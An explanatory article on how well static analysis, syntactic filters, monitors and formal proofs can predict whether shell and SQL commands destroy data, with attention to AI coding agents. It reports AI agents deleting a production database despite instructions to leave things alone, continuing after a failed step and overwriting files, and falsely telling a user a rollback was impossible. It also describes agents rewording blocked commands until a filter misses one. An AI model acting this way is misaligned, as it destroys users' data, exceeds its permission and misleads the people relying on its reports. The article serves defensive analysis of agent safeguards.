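# How well static analysis can predict the destructive effects of shell and SQL commands

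## What it means to predict that a command destroys data

A command is a line of text that a person or program gives a computer to execute immediately. Some commands can delete a lot of data. The shell is the program that runs typed commands on Linux, macOS and similar systems, and `rm notes.txt` tells it to remove a file. SQL is the standard language for querying and changing databases, and `DELETE FROM orders WHERE year < 2020;` removes every row of the table `orders` that meets the condition. Infrastructure commands create, alter and remove the servers, disks and databases that an organisation rents from a cloud provider. For example, `terraform destroy` removes every resource managed by a given configuration of the tool Terraform. None of these commands has a general undo, so people want to know what a command will do before they run it. Static analysis means examining a program or command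 without running it to try to find this out.

People who write shell scripts, which are files of commands that run one after another, need this prediction because they tend to discover a destructive mistake only when the script runs, often on somebody else's machine. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Linux updater for the games platform Steam. The script stored the path of its own folder in a variable called `STEAMROOT` and ran `rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*` to delete the old installation. When it could not determine the path, the variable stayed empty, so the shell ran `rm -fr /*` and deleted every file that the user had permission to write.

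Database operators have the same worry about statements that reach live data. People who use agents, programs in which a language model chooses commands and runs them itself, are now the third group that needs to predict whether a command will destroy data. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) screened 16,586 issue reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary, non-malicious use. They labelled 134 of the failures destructive operations and found data loss in 170. These counts show that such failures happen and can be severe, but they don't give a rate per command because they come from complaints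 that users chose to file.

### The command and the state it meets

The effect of a command *c* is the change it makes to files, a database or other resources. This change depends on the state *s*, which is every file, table, permission and variable setting when the command starts. Running *c* turns *s* into a new state, run(*c*, *s*), and the effect E(*c*, *s*) is the difference between the two states. The same command can therefore be harmless in one state and destructive in another.

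Even with a simple shell command like `mv a x`, which moves or renames the file `a`, whether data is lost depends on what already exists at the destination. The Open Group's *mv*, the page that defines the command in the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, describes the possible outcomes. If nothing called `x` exists, `a` takes that name and no data is lost. If `x` is an ordinary file, `a` replaces it and the old contents of `x` are lost. If `x` is a directory, `a` moves inside it and replaces any file already called `a`. If `a` and `x` are two names for one file, the contents survive. `mv` usually overwrites without a prompt. The standard requires one only when the user has added the option `-i`, or when the existing file is write-protected, the input comes from a terminal, and the user has not added the option `-f`.

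In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta told Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent continued as though the folder existed. Each move therefore renamed a file to the missing folder's name, and according to Slashdot, each file overwrote the one before it until only the last was left. The first move must have been harmless, since nothing had that name yet, but every later move destroyed a file even though the command had the same form.

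The state also includes the values of variables. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on a handful of cases in which the model GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. In the most common case, the model tried to point the variable `HOME` at a temporary directory and then deleted the user's real home directory by mistake. The text of a command that deletes `$HOME` is the same whether the variable points to the temporary directory or the real one.

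Researchers record this dependence in a command specification, a formal description of what a command needs and what it changes. For `rm -f -r` with a path, Lazarek and colleagues give the starting condition "something exists at this path" and the final condition "nothing exists at this path, and the command reports success". *Caruca* (2025) describes a system that derives such conditions by running commands and recording the file system before and after.

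An analysis seldom has complete information about the starting state *s*. Let *S* be the set of starting states that it cannot rule out. If *c* destroys data in none of these states, the analysis can safely pass the command, and if *c* destroys data in all of them, it can safely flag it. The prediction is uncertain when *c* destroys data in only some of them. For example, an analysis based only on the text `mv a x` cannot determine whether `x` exists, so *S* contains both harmless and destructive cases. Checking the directory would show which case applies, provided that nothing changes before the command runs.

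### Misses, false alarms and soundness

A miss (false negative) is a destructive command that the analysis passes as harmless, and a false alarm (false positive) is a harmless command that it flags as destructive. If a program sees only the text `mv a x` and passes it, it will miss every case in which an ordinary file `x` exists. If it flags the command, it will raise a false alarm whenever `x` does not exist. Changing how strict the program is trades one kind of error for the other, and only more information about the state in which the command runs can remove these errors.

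A sound analysis never misses an effect of the kind it covers. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) expresses this with sets. If E(*p*) is the set of effects that a program *p* can produce, a sound analysis computes a set Ê(*p*) that contains all of E(*p*) and possibly more. If nothing in Ê(*p*) destroys data, nothing in E(*p*) does either, so a clean result is a guarantee. An alarm doesn't prove that the program can destroy data, because the effect that raised it may be in Ê(*p*) but not in E(*p*). Soundness alone doesn't make an analysis useful, since one that flags every command is sound. The guarantee also applies only to the kind of effect covered, so an analysis that is sound for file deletion may miss database rows that the same script deletes.

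A syntactic filter permits or blocks a command by its wording or grammatical form, so it can block harmless commands and permit destructive ones. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe two coding agents that ran `DROP TABLE`, the SQL statement that deletes a whole table, on production systems. Both times, the table was a scratch table that the developer had recently made and intended to rebuild, so a filter on the phrase `DROP TABLE` would have raised a false alarm. A filter on `rm` would permit `mv a x` even if the folder already held a file named `x`, which the command would overwrite.

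A script's wording can be a misleading guide to its effects, because changing one character can reverse the condition under which it deletes files. ShellCheck, a popular program that compares shell scripts with a list of hard-coded patterns, warns about the line in the Steam updater. Lazarek and colleagues also tested it on two attempted repairs. The first deletes files only if the folder is *not* the root of the file system. The second differs by one character and deletes files only if the folder *is* the root. ShellCheck did not identify the first as safe or the second as plainly wrong.

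### What people mean by "destructive"

Destroying data can mean at least four different things. A command can delete the data. It can overwrite the data, as `mv a x` may do, and a filter that looks for deletion keywords will miss this. It can leave the data intact but inaccessible to its owner, for instance after a change of permissions or the loss of an encryption key. It can also remove data that can be restored from a backup. For prediction, a command is destructive if running it deletes, overwrites or makes unreachable data that someone needed.

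Whether a backup can restore deleted data depends on the command's environment, and even the data's owners may be wrong about it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that a Chicago professor lost a year of lecture notes to an AI agent and later recovered them through the file-syncing service Dropbox. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes an agent that mistook a production database for the test one, where backups saved only part of the data. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes an AI that deleted a user's database and told him that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data.

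The word "needed" makes the definition hard to apply, because a program can't tell from the contents of a disk whether anyone needs them. Salomon and colleagues point out that in the scratch-table episode, nothing in the controls distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before the statement ran. An analysis can at best predict that a table will be deleted. Information about whether anyone needs the table has to come from another source, such as a naming rule, a list of protected resources or a person.

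Published definitions disagree about whether an operation must be irreversible to count as destructive. Al Hasan and Biswas count an operation only if it is irreversible and nobody authorised it, which excludes the scratch tables because their deletion was authorised, even if it was irreversible. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which AI applications call outside tools, includes a hint that toolmakers can use to mark a tool as destructive. The protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines the hint as meaning that a tool can perform "destructive updates", while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it as meaning that the tool performs irreversible actions. Overwriting a file that has a full version history would fit the protocol's wording but not the guide's. The two human coders in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) checked 60 tools and disagreed five times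 about whether a tool was destructive. All five disagreements involved actions that they judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

Few tools have a usable label either. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools in which 65.8% set the destructive hint. Most of those tools are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools have a classification that applies, and 3.1% declare a destructive operation. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined a random sample of servers (the programs that offer the tools) and found that 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none.

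### Five classes of reversibility

Commands can instead be classified by what it would take to get the old state back, rather than with a yes-or-no label. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five such classes in *Can You Undo It?* and have assigned one to each of 536 MCP tools in a draft registry. The examples below come from that registry. Git records successive versions of a project, and SQLite is a small database that keeps its data in a single file.

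| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, since no outside state changes | Showing changes staged for the next Git commit |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Making a Git commit |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action, at bounded cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Creating an SQLite table |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Clearing Git's staging area |
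| R4 | Irreversible | No action can recall or compensate for the consequence | Running an SQLite statement that changes data |

R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only under three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, through a version history or a copy made before the command ran. Whoever ran the command must already be able to write that state back without help. No outside party must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

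Under these rules, `mv a x` has no fixed class. If `x` does not exist and nobody outside is watching the folder, moving the file back restores everything, and the case is R1. If `x` exists and has no copy, the case is R4. If there is a saved copy, the case is R1 when the user can restore it alone and R3 when only an administrator can reach it. An R4 label does not by itself mean that a command will destroy data, because the scheme also covers other effects. For example, sending a message to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because the readers have already read it.

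The registry's labels remain unsettled. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 entries and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The 51% match rate should not be read as accuracy, because Sufi is a coauthor, an AI system proposed 139 of the ratings, which Sufi approved in batches, and there was no independent second reviewer. The registry is also a draft written with AI assistance, so it can hardly serve as a reference standard. In addition, the sample included every R1 and R2 entry, which overrepresented these rare classes. Weighting the results by each class's share of the registry raises the match rate to about 74%.

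The distribution of the disagreements is more informative than their number. Of the 31 entries the registry puts in R1, the review left one there and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences partly to assumptions about who might observe a change, who can perform the recovery, and whether a possible failure should count. These are questions about the deployment, which a reviewer cannot settle from a tool's name and description.

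They also compared the registry with the tools' own MCP hints. Their rule for converting hints to classes puts read-only tools in R0 and tools that reach outside systems in R4. It puts the remaining tools in R3 if they are marked destructive and in R1 otherwise. The two classifications differed for 118 of 481 comparable tools, with the hint-based class higher for 85 and lower for 33. Again, neither classification has been established as correct. Thirteen of the mismatches were unavoidable, because the registry places 13 of the comparable tools in R2 and no combination of hints yields that class. Ten tools that the registry places in R4 carried a read-only hint, and anyone who relies on such hints would want to check those ten first.

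### When the undo is tested

Experiments can test the claim that a change is reversible, and Waghmare and Sufi ran several. For Git and SQLite, they tested six tools in 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts, and compared the state before the action with the state after the attempted recovery. A full repeat gave identical results. They chose the scenarios to test particular claims, so the results can confirm or contradict those claims but don't show how often recovery works in general.

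An ordinary Git commit matched its R1 label, because the documented undo, a "soft reset", restored everything that was measured. When the commit completed a merge of two branches, the same undo restored the files but lost the markers that record a merge in progress. In a third scenario, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, so stepping back by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake in place.

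Similar problems occurred in SQLite. Creating a table and then dropping it restored the database, except that a table with automatic numbering left behind an empty internal table, which R2 allows. If someone had inserted a row before the drop, that row was lost even though the database exactly matched its starting state. Changes to existing rows became permanent before the tool returned, so a later `ROLLBACK`, the SQL command for abandoning unfinished changes, could not undo them. The experimenters could recover the old values only where they had saved them beforehand. Their reverse update changed a row only if it still held the agent's value, so it did not overwrite later changes.

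A companion test on plain files showed the same hazard. Restoring a whole file from a snapshot erased a colleague's later edit every time. A merge that compared the versions kept the edit if it was in a separate paragraph and stopped if it touched the same line. An undo is therefore another command that can destroy data, depending on the state in which it runs.

### The order of the task

The Steam line `rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*` illustrates the steps of prediction. An analysis first reads the text, which contains a command for deleting whole folders. It then works out what will run after shell expansion, which replaces variables, wildcards and embedded commands with text. `STEAMROOT` may be empty, for example. Next, the analysis predicts which files would be deleted, given what is on the disk. No program can complete these steps correctly for every possible command, so some cases remain uncertain,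 and a further step judges how likely and how serious the damage is. Finally, someone or a preset rule decides whether to permit the command, block it or ask a person.

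## What cannot be decided before a command runs

No program can predict the effects of every possible command. A short proof shows that this is true even when the starting state is fully known and the program only has to predict whether a command will delete the file `notes.txt`.

### The halting problem in one line of shell

Suppose there is a perfect predictor, a program that reads any command and always reports correctly, in finite time, whether the command would delete `notes.txt`. Take any program P and build the command `P; rm notes.txt`. The semicolon makes the shell wait for P to finish before running `rm`. Assume that the file exists and that P runs inside a simulation that prevents it from touching the file or stopping the shell.

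1. If P finishes, the shell goes on to `rm` and deletes the file.
2. If P runs forever, the shell never reaches `rm` and the file survives.
3. The command therefore deletes the file exactly when P finishes, so a correct prediction about the command also settles whether P finishes.

A perfect predictor would thus solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this. Suppose that a program H could. Someone could then write a program G that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program finishes when its input is its own text. G loops forever if H predicts that the program finishes, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong. Therefore neither H nor the perfect predictor can exist.

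Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, makes the same argument about a program that solves a puzzle and then opens a safe. He also describes a loop that is easy to read but that nobody can yet certify as safe. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. If that operation is `rm notes.txt`, the file is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so proving the script harmless would prove the conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the script would run for a very long time without deleting the file.

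If a script deletes a file from a given starting state, a simulation that runs long enough will reach the deletion and prove the script destructive. If the simulation has reached no deletion after a million steps, the next step may still delete the file. So although simulation can eventually confirm every destructive program, no analysis can confirm that every harmless program is harmless.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

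Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the limit beyond halting. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide a property of what programs compute if some programs have the property and others lack it. Two programs that compute the same thing must both have such a property or both lack it, even if they are worded differently. Whether running a script deletes a file is a property of its behaviour, while whether its text contains `rm` is a property of its wording, which a program can easily check.

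The original theorem concerns the results that programs produce, but a script can delete a file without ever producing a result. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore restates the theorem for the actions a program performs. The proof constructs a program that simulates another program, P, without carrying out P's actions, and then behaves like a known harmful program. The constructed program is harmful exactly when P finishes.

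*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers the set of all programs equivalent to one known dangerous program. The set is infinite, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide which programs belong to it. A denylist can therefore block many equivalent rewrites of an entry but can't recognise all of them. The same difficulty arises in SQL when deciding whether two queries are equivalent.

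Rice's theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program in a language that can express any computation. It is still possible to tell that `echo hello` deletes nothing, and Rice remarked that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". Restricted languages can also be decidable. If every permitted program finishes within a number of steps that can be computed from its text, running it for that long settles the question, as Amer and colleagues point out. Restricting only the format of programs doesn't make the question decidable if they can still express every computation.

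A sound analysis, one that misses no harmful program, can still exist, but Amer and colleagues prove that it must raise false alarms on infinitely many harmless programs. The result covers all possible programs, most of which nobody will ever write, so it sets no minimum on the average error rate in ordinary use.

### Finite computers and time limits

The question is decidable for real computers because their memory is finite, so a program must eventually finish or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states, and simulating that many steps gives the answer. For only 100 bits, however, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for AI agents. With limits on an agent's context and running time, safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete,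 which makes it at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input. Nobody knows a fast general method for PSPACE-complete problems.

If the system instead stops every script after *T* steps, a check can simulate all *T* steps and be certain, but Pérez-Acle proves that no check can be always right and much faster than this on every script. The proof uses a script that runs the check on the script's own text and then does the opposite of what the check predicts, so any verdict that arrives early enough for the script to act on it is wrong. He tried eight checks against such scripts, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The check that simulated all *T* steps was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half of them and one that searched the text for the forbidden operation.

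### The price of each way out

Since an analysis can't be perfect, it can flag every command whose effects it can't determine. The analyser in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* treats `eval`, which runs text that a script may have assembled while running, as capable of every effect. It treats launching another program the same way unless it has also analysed that program. This keeps the analysis sound, but it also flags harmless commands such as `eval "echo hello"`.

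Pérez-Acle tested an even cruder rule on all machines of a simple type with three to five states. The rule passed a machine only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. It never passed a harmful machine, but the share of harmless machines it passed fell from 71.9% at three states to 47.3% at five. Abstract interpretation, which runs a program on summaries of values instead of actual values, can reduce such false alarms while still passing no harmful program.

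Another option is to restrict what people may write. Linux does this with eBPF, a format for small programs that extend its kernel. A verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe, so programmers have to rewrite or give up some harmless ones. The shell is hard to restrict like this because its main job is to start other programs. The script `python3 job.py` uses almost no shell features but can do whatever Python can.

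An analysis can also explore only a bounded number of steps or paths. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* proposes searching every possible sequence of an agent's tool calls up to a fixed length. With ten declared kinds of action, one symbol for anything undeclared and a length of eight, there are 11⁸ sequences, or about 214 million, which a computer can search completely. The search would miss a violation that needs nine calls, so the design relies on a run-time check to catch it.

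Watching a program for a limited number of steps can miss unsafe behavior, and how often it does depends on the programs. In Pérez-Acle's test of 2.2 million random programs, watching the first eight steps caught every unsafe program with four instructions but missed 30.2% of unsafe programs with 24 instructions. Watching 128 steps missed none.

The remaining choice is to accept missing some destructive commands, as pattern-matching tools do. These tools can be fast and raise few false alarms, but a clean result is only evidence that a command is safe. That evidence is stronger the more closely the command resembles those the tool was tested on.

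### Checks, monitors and rewriters

Other mechanisms can easily enforce some rules that no static check can enforce exactly. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) analyses which rules three kinds of mechanism can enforce. A static check accepts or rejects a program before it runs. A monitor watches the program run and intervenes when the program is about to break a rule. A rewriter changes the program beforehand so that it cannot break the rule, but must preserve the behaviour of programs that already obeyed the rule.

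Static checks can exactly enforce all decidable rules, and only those. Monitors can also enforce some undecidable rules, and rewriters can enforce some rules that monitors cannot. The only decidable rule that rewriters cannot enforce is one that no program satisfies, because they would have no acceptable program to return. The examples in the table come from the paper.

| Rule for the program | Static check | Monitor | Rewriter |
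|---|---|---|---|
| It finishes within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| It behaves as if a secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| It finishes on at least one input | No | No | No |

A static check can decide whether a program obeys a rule about its first 100 steps by simulating those steps on every input the program could read in that time. Predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever write to the boot sector, the part of a disk from which the computer starts, would require solving the halting problem, which no static check can do. A monitor that watches the program run can instead detect the write when it is about to happen.

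A monitor cannot enforce the secret-file rule because the rule depends on how the program's behaviour compares with what the program would have done if the file were absent. A rewriter can enforce it by replacing every listing of the folder with one that omits the file, without having to determine whether the original program would have broken the rule.

An operating system that refuses to delete anything in a protected folder acts as a monitor for destructive commands. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can prevent every forbidden action without stopping any harmless program, provided that someone has listed the forbidden actions and that the monitor can observe and stop every action. Hamlen and colleagues point out that static checks still have a practical advantage, because they find the problem before the script runs. A monitor may stop a script halfway, after it has made changes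 that somebody must roll back.

### When the information is missing

Hamlen and colleagues distinguish mechanisms that lack computing power from mechanisms that cannot observe the information they need. Missing information can prevent a reliable prediction even for commands without loops, and a faster computer cannot supply it.

**The state is unknown.** In `rm draft && rm final`, `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds. *Caruca* specifies that `rm` with one name succeeds only if the name belongs to an ordinary file, and fails if it belongs to a directory or to nothing. The command therefore deletes `final` if `draft` is an ordinary file, but not if `draft` is missing. As with `mv a x`, the text alone doesn't determine the outcome, and each further unknown condition can double the number of cases.

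**The state can change between check and execution.** Suppose a check correctly finds no file called `x` and allows `mv a x`. If a backup job then creates `x` before the command runs, the move overwrites it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. Waiting for a person's approval gives the state more time to change. The reliable remedy is to make the check and the change one indivisible operation, as with a database update that changes a row only if the row still holds the expected value.

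Agents are exposed to this flaw because other events can happen between their tool calls. *Mind the Gap* (2025) introduced a benchmark for the problem and three defences: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and merging two tool calls into one. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the benchmark has 66 tasks, and the combined defences reduced the share of executed runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%.

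**A command's text does not show what the user wanted.** Suppose two people have identical disks, and each person's agent proposes `rm -r photos-2019`. One person asked the agent to delete the folder, and the other asked for a smaller copy of each photo. The command, the state and the effect are the same in both cases, so an analysis based only on these must give the same verdict twice and be wrong once. Franco and Gershenson call danger partly subjective, since Alice may regard a program as safe if it harms Bob but not her. Their proofs avoid this problem by assuming that somebody has already identified a dangerous program.

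### Authors who adapt to the check

Honest mistakes are easier to catch than scripts written to evade a check. Only 1.6% of Pérez-Acle's random programs were unsafe, and at every program length, half of the unsafe ones performed the forbidden operation within the first six steps. A short simulation catches most programs like these, but every shortcut failed against the scripts he built to defeat particular checks. Random programs are a poor model of what people write, so the percentages don't carry over to real shell scripts, but the difference between accidental and deliberate cases doesn't depend on them.

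An agent that rewords a blocked command until some version runs is searching for wordings that the filter misses, even if its only goal is to finish its task. If the filter misses 2% of the wordings of a destructive command and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Amer and colleagues express the consequence as a lower bound on expected loss. Let α be the probability that an adversary is behind a given use of the guarded system, σ the probability that such an adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss this causes. The expected loss per use is at least ασλ, however rarely the guard errs on ordinary outputs. If one use in 1,000 is hostile, half of the hostile attempts succeed and each success costs at least $100,000, the expected loss is at least $50 per use. A sound analysis makes σ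 zero for the effects it covers, as long as the state has not changed since the check.

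## Matching the text of a command against rules

The easiest way to judge a command is to compare its text with a list of rules. Such a syntactic filter needs no access to the disk or the database, and several makers of coding agents build one into their products. The filters differ in how they compare text and in what they do with a command that matches no rule.

### How rules match

A prefix rule matches any command that begins with a given text. In an example from *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, a manual page for Google's Gemini CLI, a rule for `git` covers `git status` and `git log`. If a filter compares only characters, a rule for `rm` also matches `rmdir`, which is a false alarm because `rmdir` removes only empty folders.

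Comparing whole words avoids this. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex treats a command as a list of arguments and compares them with the rule one by one. The rule `["gh", "pr", "view"]` covers `gh pr view 7888`, which displays a proposed change on the code-hosting site GitHub. It doesn't cover `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, which also just displays a proposed change, because an option comes before `view`.

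A wildcard rule contains a `*` that stands for any text. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rule `git log *` covers every use of `git log`, which displays a project's history. The rule `ls *` covers only the command `ls`, while `ls*`, without the space, also covers a different program called `lsof`. In the rule `git * main`, the star can stand for any operation, so the rule covers both `git log main` and `git branch -D main`, which deletes the branch `main`. Claude Code warns users at startup if they have permitted commands with a rule of this form.

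A keyword rule matches text anywhere in a command. People often write them as regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The *Tool Permissions* page in the manual for Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, recommends the pattern `\brm\b`. Each `\b` marks the edge of a word, so the pattern matches `rm` but not `storm`. It still matches `echo "rm deletes files"`, which only prints a sentence.

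A syntax-tree rule relies on a parser, a program that uses the shell's grammar to break the text into commands and their arguments. The parser splits `git add . && rm notes.txt` into two commands, and the filter checks each one. Without this step, a prefix rule that permits `git add` would permit the whole line, including the deletion.

Parsers differ in how much of the language they handle. Codex splits a script only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a redirection (which sends output to a file), Codex leaves it whole, so a rule that permits `git add` no longer covers it. Claude Code also looks inside nested commands, so a rule that makes it ask before `git clean`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track, applies even when that command is inside an `echo`. If Claude Code can't fully parse a command,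 it asks the user rather than treating the command as read-only.

Parsing also lets a filter recognise some equivalent rewrites. Claude Code ignores `timeout 30` at the start of a command, because `timeout` only limits how long the rest may run. In PowerShell, the Windows shell, it treats `dir` and `ls` as other names for `Get-ChildItem`. It also asks the user for approval before running the search program `find` with the `-delete` option, even if a wildcard rule permits `find`. Developers had to add each of these cases by hand, and by Rice's theorem no such collection can cover every rewrite.

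### Commands that no rule mentions

An allowlist blocks or requires confirmation for any command it doesn't mention, while a denylist permits it. Google's manual gives examples of both. If the user permits only `git` and `npm`, Gemini CLI blocks `ls -l`, which only lists files. If the user blocks only `rm`, Gemini CLI runs `git status`, but the rule would also allow `mv a x`, which can overwrite an existing file named `x`.

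A denylist can miss a destructive command that its rules don't anticipate, and an allowlist can raise a false alarm on a harmless one. Users notice a false alarm immediately and can add a rule to prevent the next one, but they may not notice a miss until they look for the lost data.

An allowlist can still permit destructive commands. It is sound only if every command its rules permit is free of the effect in question, and few program names guarantee that. `echo hello` prints a word, but `echo hello > notes.txt` replaces the contents of `notes.txt`. To catch this, Claude Code checks the file after the `>` against a separate set of rules about editing. A rule that permits `npm test` is harder to make safe, because that command runs whatever the project's files define as its tests.

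Some filters have an option besides allowing or blocking a command that matches no rule. Zed asks the user by default, though the user can set it to allow or block such commands instead. Docker's agent labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, and a "safety mode" determines what happens when no rule matches. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, the code editor Cursor can run unlisted commands in a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, and run listed commands outside it. The sandbox lets commands write to the project's own folders, so it doesn't by itself prevent `mv a x` from overwriting a file there.

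When two rules match the same command, these filters let a rule that blocks override one that permits. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks `aws *` (every command for Amazon's cloud) also blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored data, even if another rule permits it. Products resolve other conflicts differently. If one rule permits a command and another requires the user's approval, Claude Code checks the approval rule first and asks the user, while Docker checks the permitting rule first and runs the command immediately.

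### One rule set and five commands

This example shows how a filter's handling of unmatched commands affects its errors. Suppose a folder contains the files `a`, `x` and `notes.txt`. Somebody needs all three, no copies exist, and nothing in the folder is called `reports`. The filter flags any command that contains the word `rm` and permits any other command whose first word is `ls` or `echo`.

| Command | Effect in this folder | Matching rule | Filter passes unmatched commands | Filter flags unmatched commands |
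|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -l` | Lists the files | Permit | Correct | Correct |
| `rm notes.txt` | Deletes a needed file | Flag | Correct | Correct |
| `mv a x` | Overwrites a needed file | None | Miss | Correct |
| `echo "rm deletes files"` | Prints a sentence | Both | False alarm | False alarm |
| `mkdir reports` | Creates a folder | None | Correct | False alarm |
| Total | | | 1 miss, 1 false alarm | 0 misses, 2 false alarms |

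With a parser, the filter could apply the first rule to command names only. This would remove the false alarm about `echo`, where `rm` is part of a sentence. The filter would then have one miss and no false alarms if it passes unmatched commands, or no misses and one false alarm if it flags them.

The parser doesn't help with `mv a x`, because the command's text is already clear. Adding `mv` to the flagged words would catch the command in this folder, where `x` exists, but would raise a false alarm in any folder where it doesn't.

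### ShellCheck on documented bugs

More than 60% of popular shell projects on GitHub use ShellCheck, a pattern-based checker. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs, and on corrected versions of the same scripts.

The researchers made the test generous to ShellCheck by turning on all its optional checks and counting a bug as found if any warning related to it, even one that didn't describe the problem. For example, a backup program for Ubuntu contained a condition that always had the same result. ShellCheck did not detect this but printed a general warning about a coding habit on that line, so they counted the bug as found.

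On this basis, ShellCheck found 42 of the 116 bugs, or 36%. Eighteen of the 42 were in a single backup script for the MongoDB database, which marked comments with `//`, as in C, instead of the shell's `#`. The other 24 came from 18 scripts. The collection also includes bugs that destroy nothing, such as commands that always fail and loops that never end, so the 36% isn't a detection rate for destructive commands.

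When the researchers ran ShellCheck on the corrected scripts, it no longer gave the relevant warning for 35 of the 42 bugs but repeated it for the other seven. The Steam script shows how a warning can persist after a fix. ShellCheck's 2015 version gave no relevant warning about the script. ShellCheck's developers later added a check for the pattern that had caused the disaster, as they also did after an installer for Nvidia graphics drivers deleted the system folder `/usr`. The Steam check looks only for the pattern, so it prints the same warning even if the script first makes sure that `STEAMROOT` isn't empty.

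The researchers then slightly reworded the 19 scripts in which ShellCheck had found something, without changing their behaviour or bugs. Sometimes they put repeated text into a variable, much as `echo hello` can be rewritten as `w=hello; echo "$w"`. ShellCheck found none of the 42 bugs in the new versions. SaSh, the researchers' own analyser, found all of them by simulating what the scripts do.

ShellCheck's drop from 42 detections to zero shows that all 42 depended on details of wording that had nothing to do with whether the bug was there. It doesn't show how often ShellCheck would miss a bug because a programmer happened to phrase it unusually. The researchers rewrote only bugs that ShellCheck had caught, so its score could not rise, and they chose the changes to test its dependence on wording.

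### A proof about words

A more rigorous method of checking can't repair a rule that concerns only text. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that formally verifies an agent's plans, which means that it proves mathematically that they obey a set of rules. It works in three steps:

1. A language model writes a plan that lists which tools the agent will call, in what order and under what conditions.
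2. Dafny, an automated proof tool, tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. If it can't, the model revises the plan, up to a fixed number of attempts.
3. While the agent works, a monitor compares each call with the rules and blocks any call that would break one. This also covers cases in which the proof failed or the agent departed from its plan.

He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with each of four language models, and the agents never broke a rule. The competing methods kept at most 93% of the tasks in any test free of violations.

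A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers checked and completed them by hand. One rule for database tasks reads, in slightly simplified notation:

for every query *q*: contains(*q*, "DELETE") ⇒ contains(*q*, "WHERE")

A rule that blocks `DELETE` without `WHERE` is meant to stop statements such as `DELETE FROM orders;`, which removes every row. The rule allows `DELETE FROM orders WHERE year < 2020;`, which removes only some of the orders if the table covers 2015 to 2026, but also removes every row if all the orders date from before 2020.

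Dafny can prove that every query in a plan obeys the rule, but the proof doesn't show how many rows will be lost, because the rule doesn't depend on what the database contains. The rule can also raise false alarms. For example, `SELECT 'DELETE';` only returns a word, but it breaks the rule because it contains `DELETE` without `WHERE`.

The perfect score therefore means that the agents followed the written rules. A query that emptied a table would not have lowered the score if it contained `WHERE`. The researchers separately checked whether each task ended in the intended state. This check could reveal such a loss, but only after it had happened.

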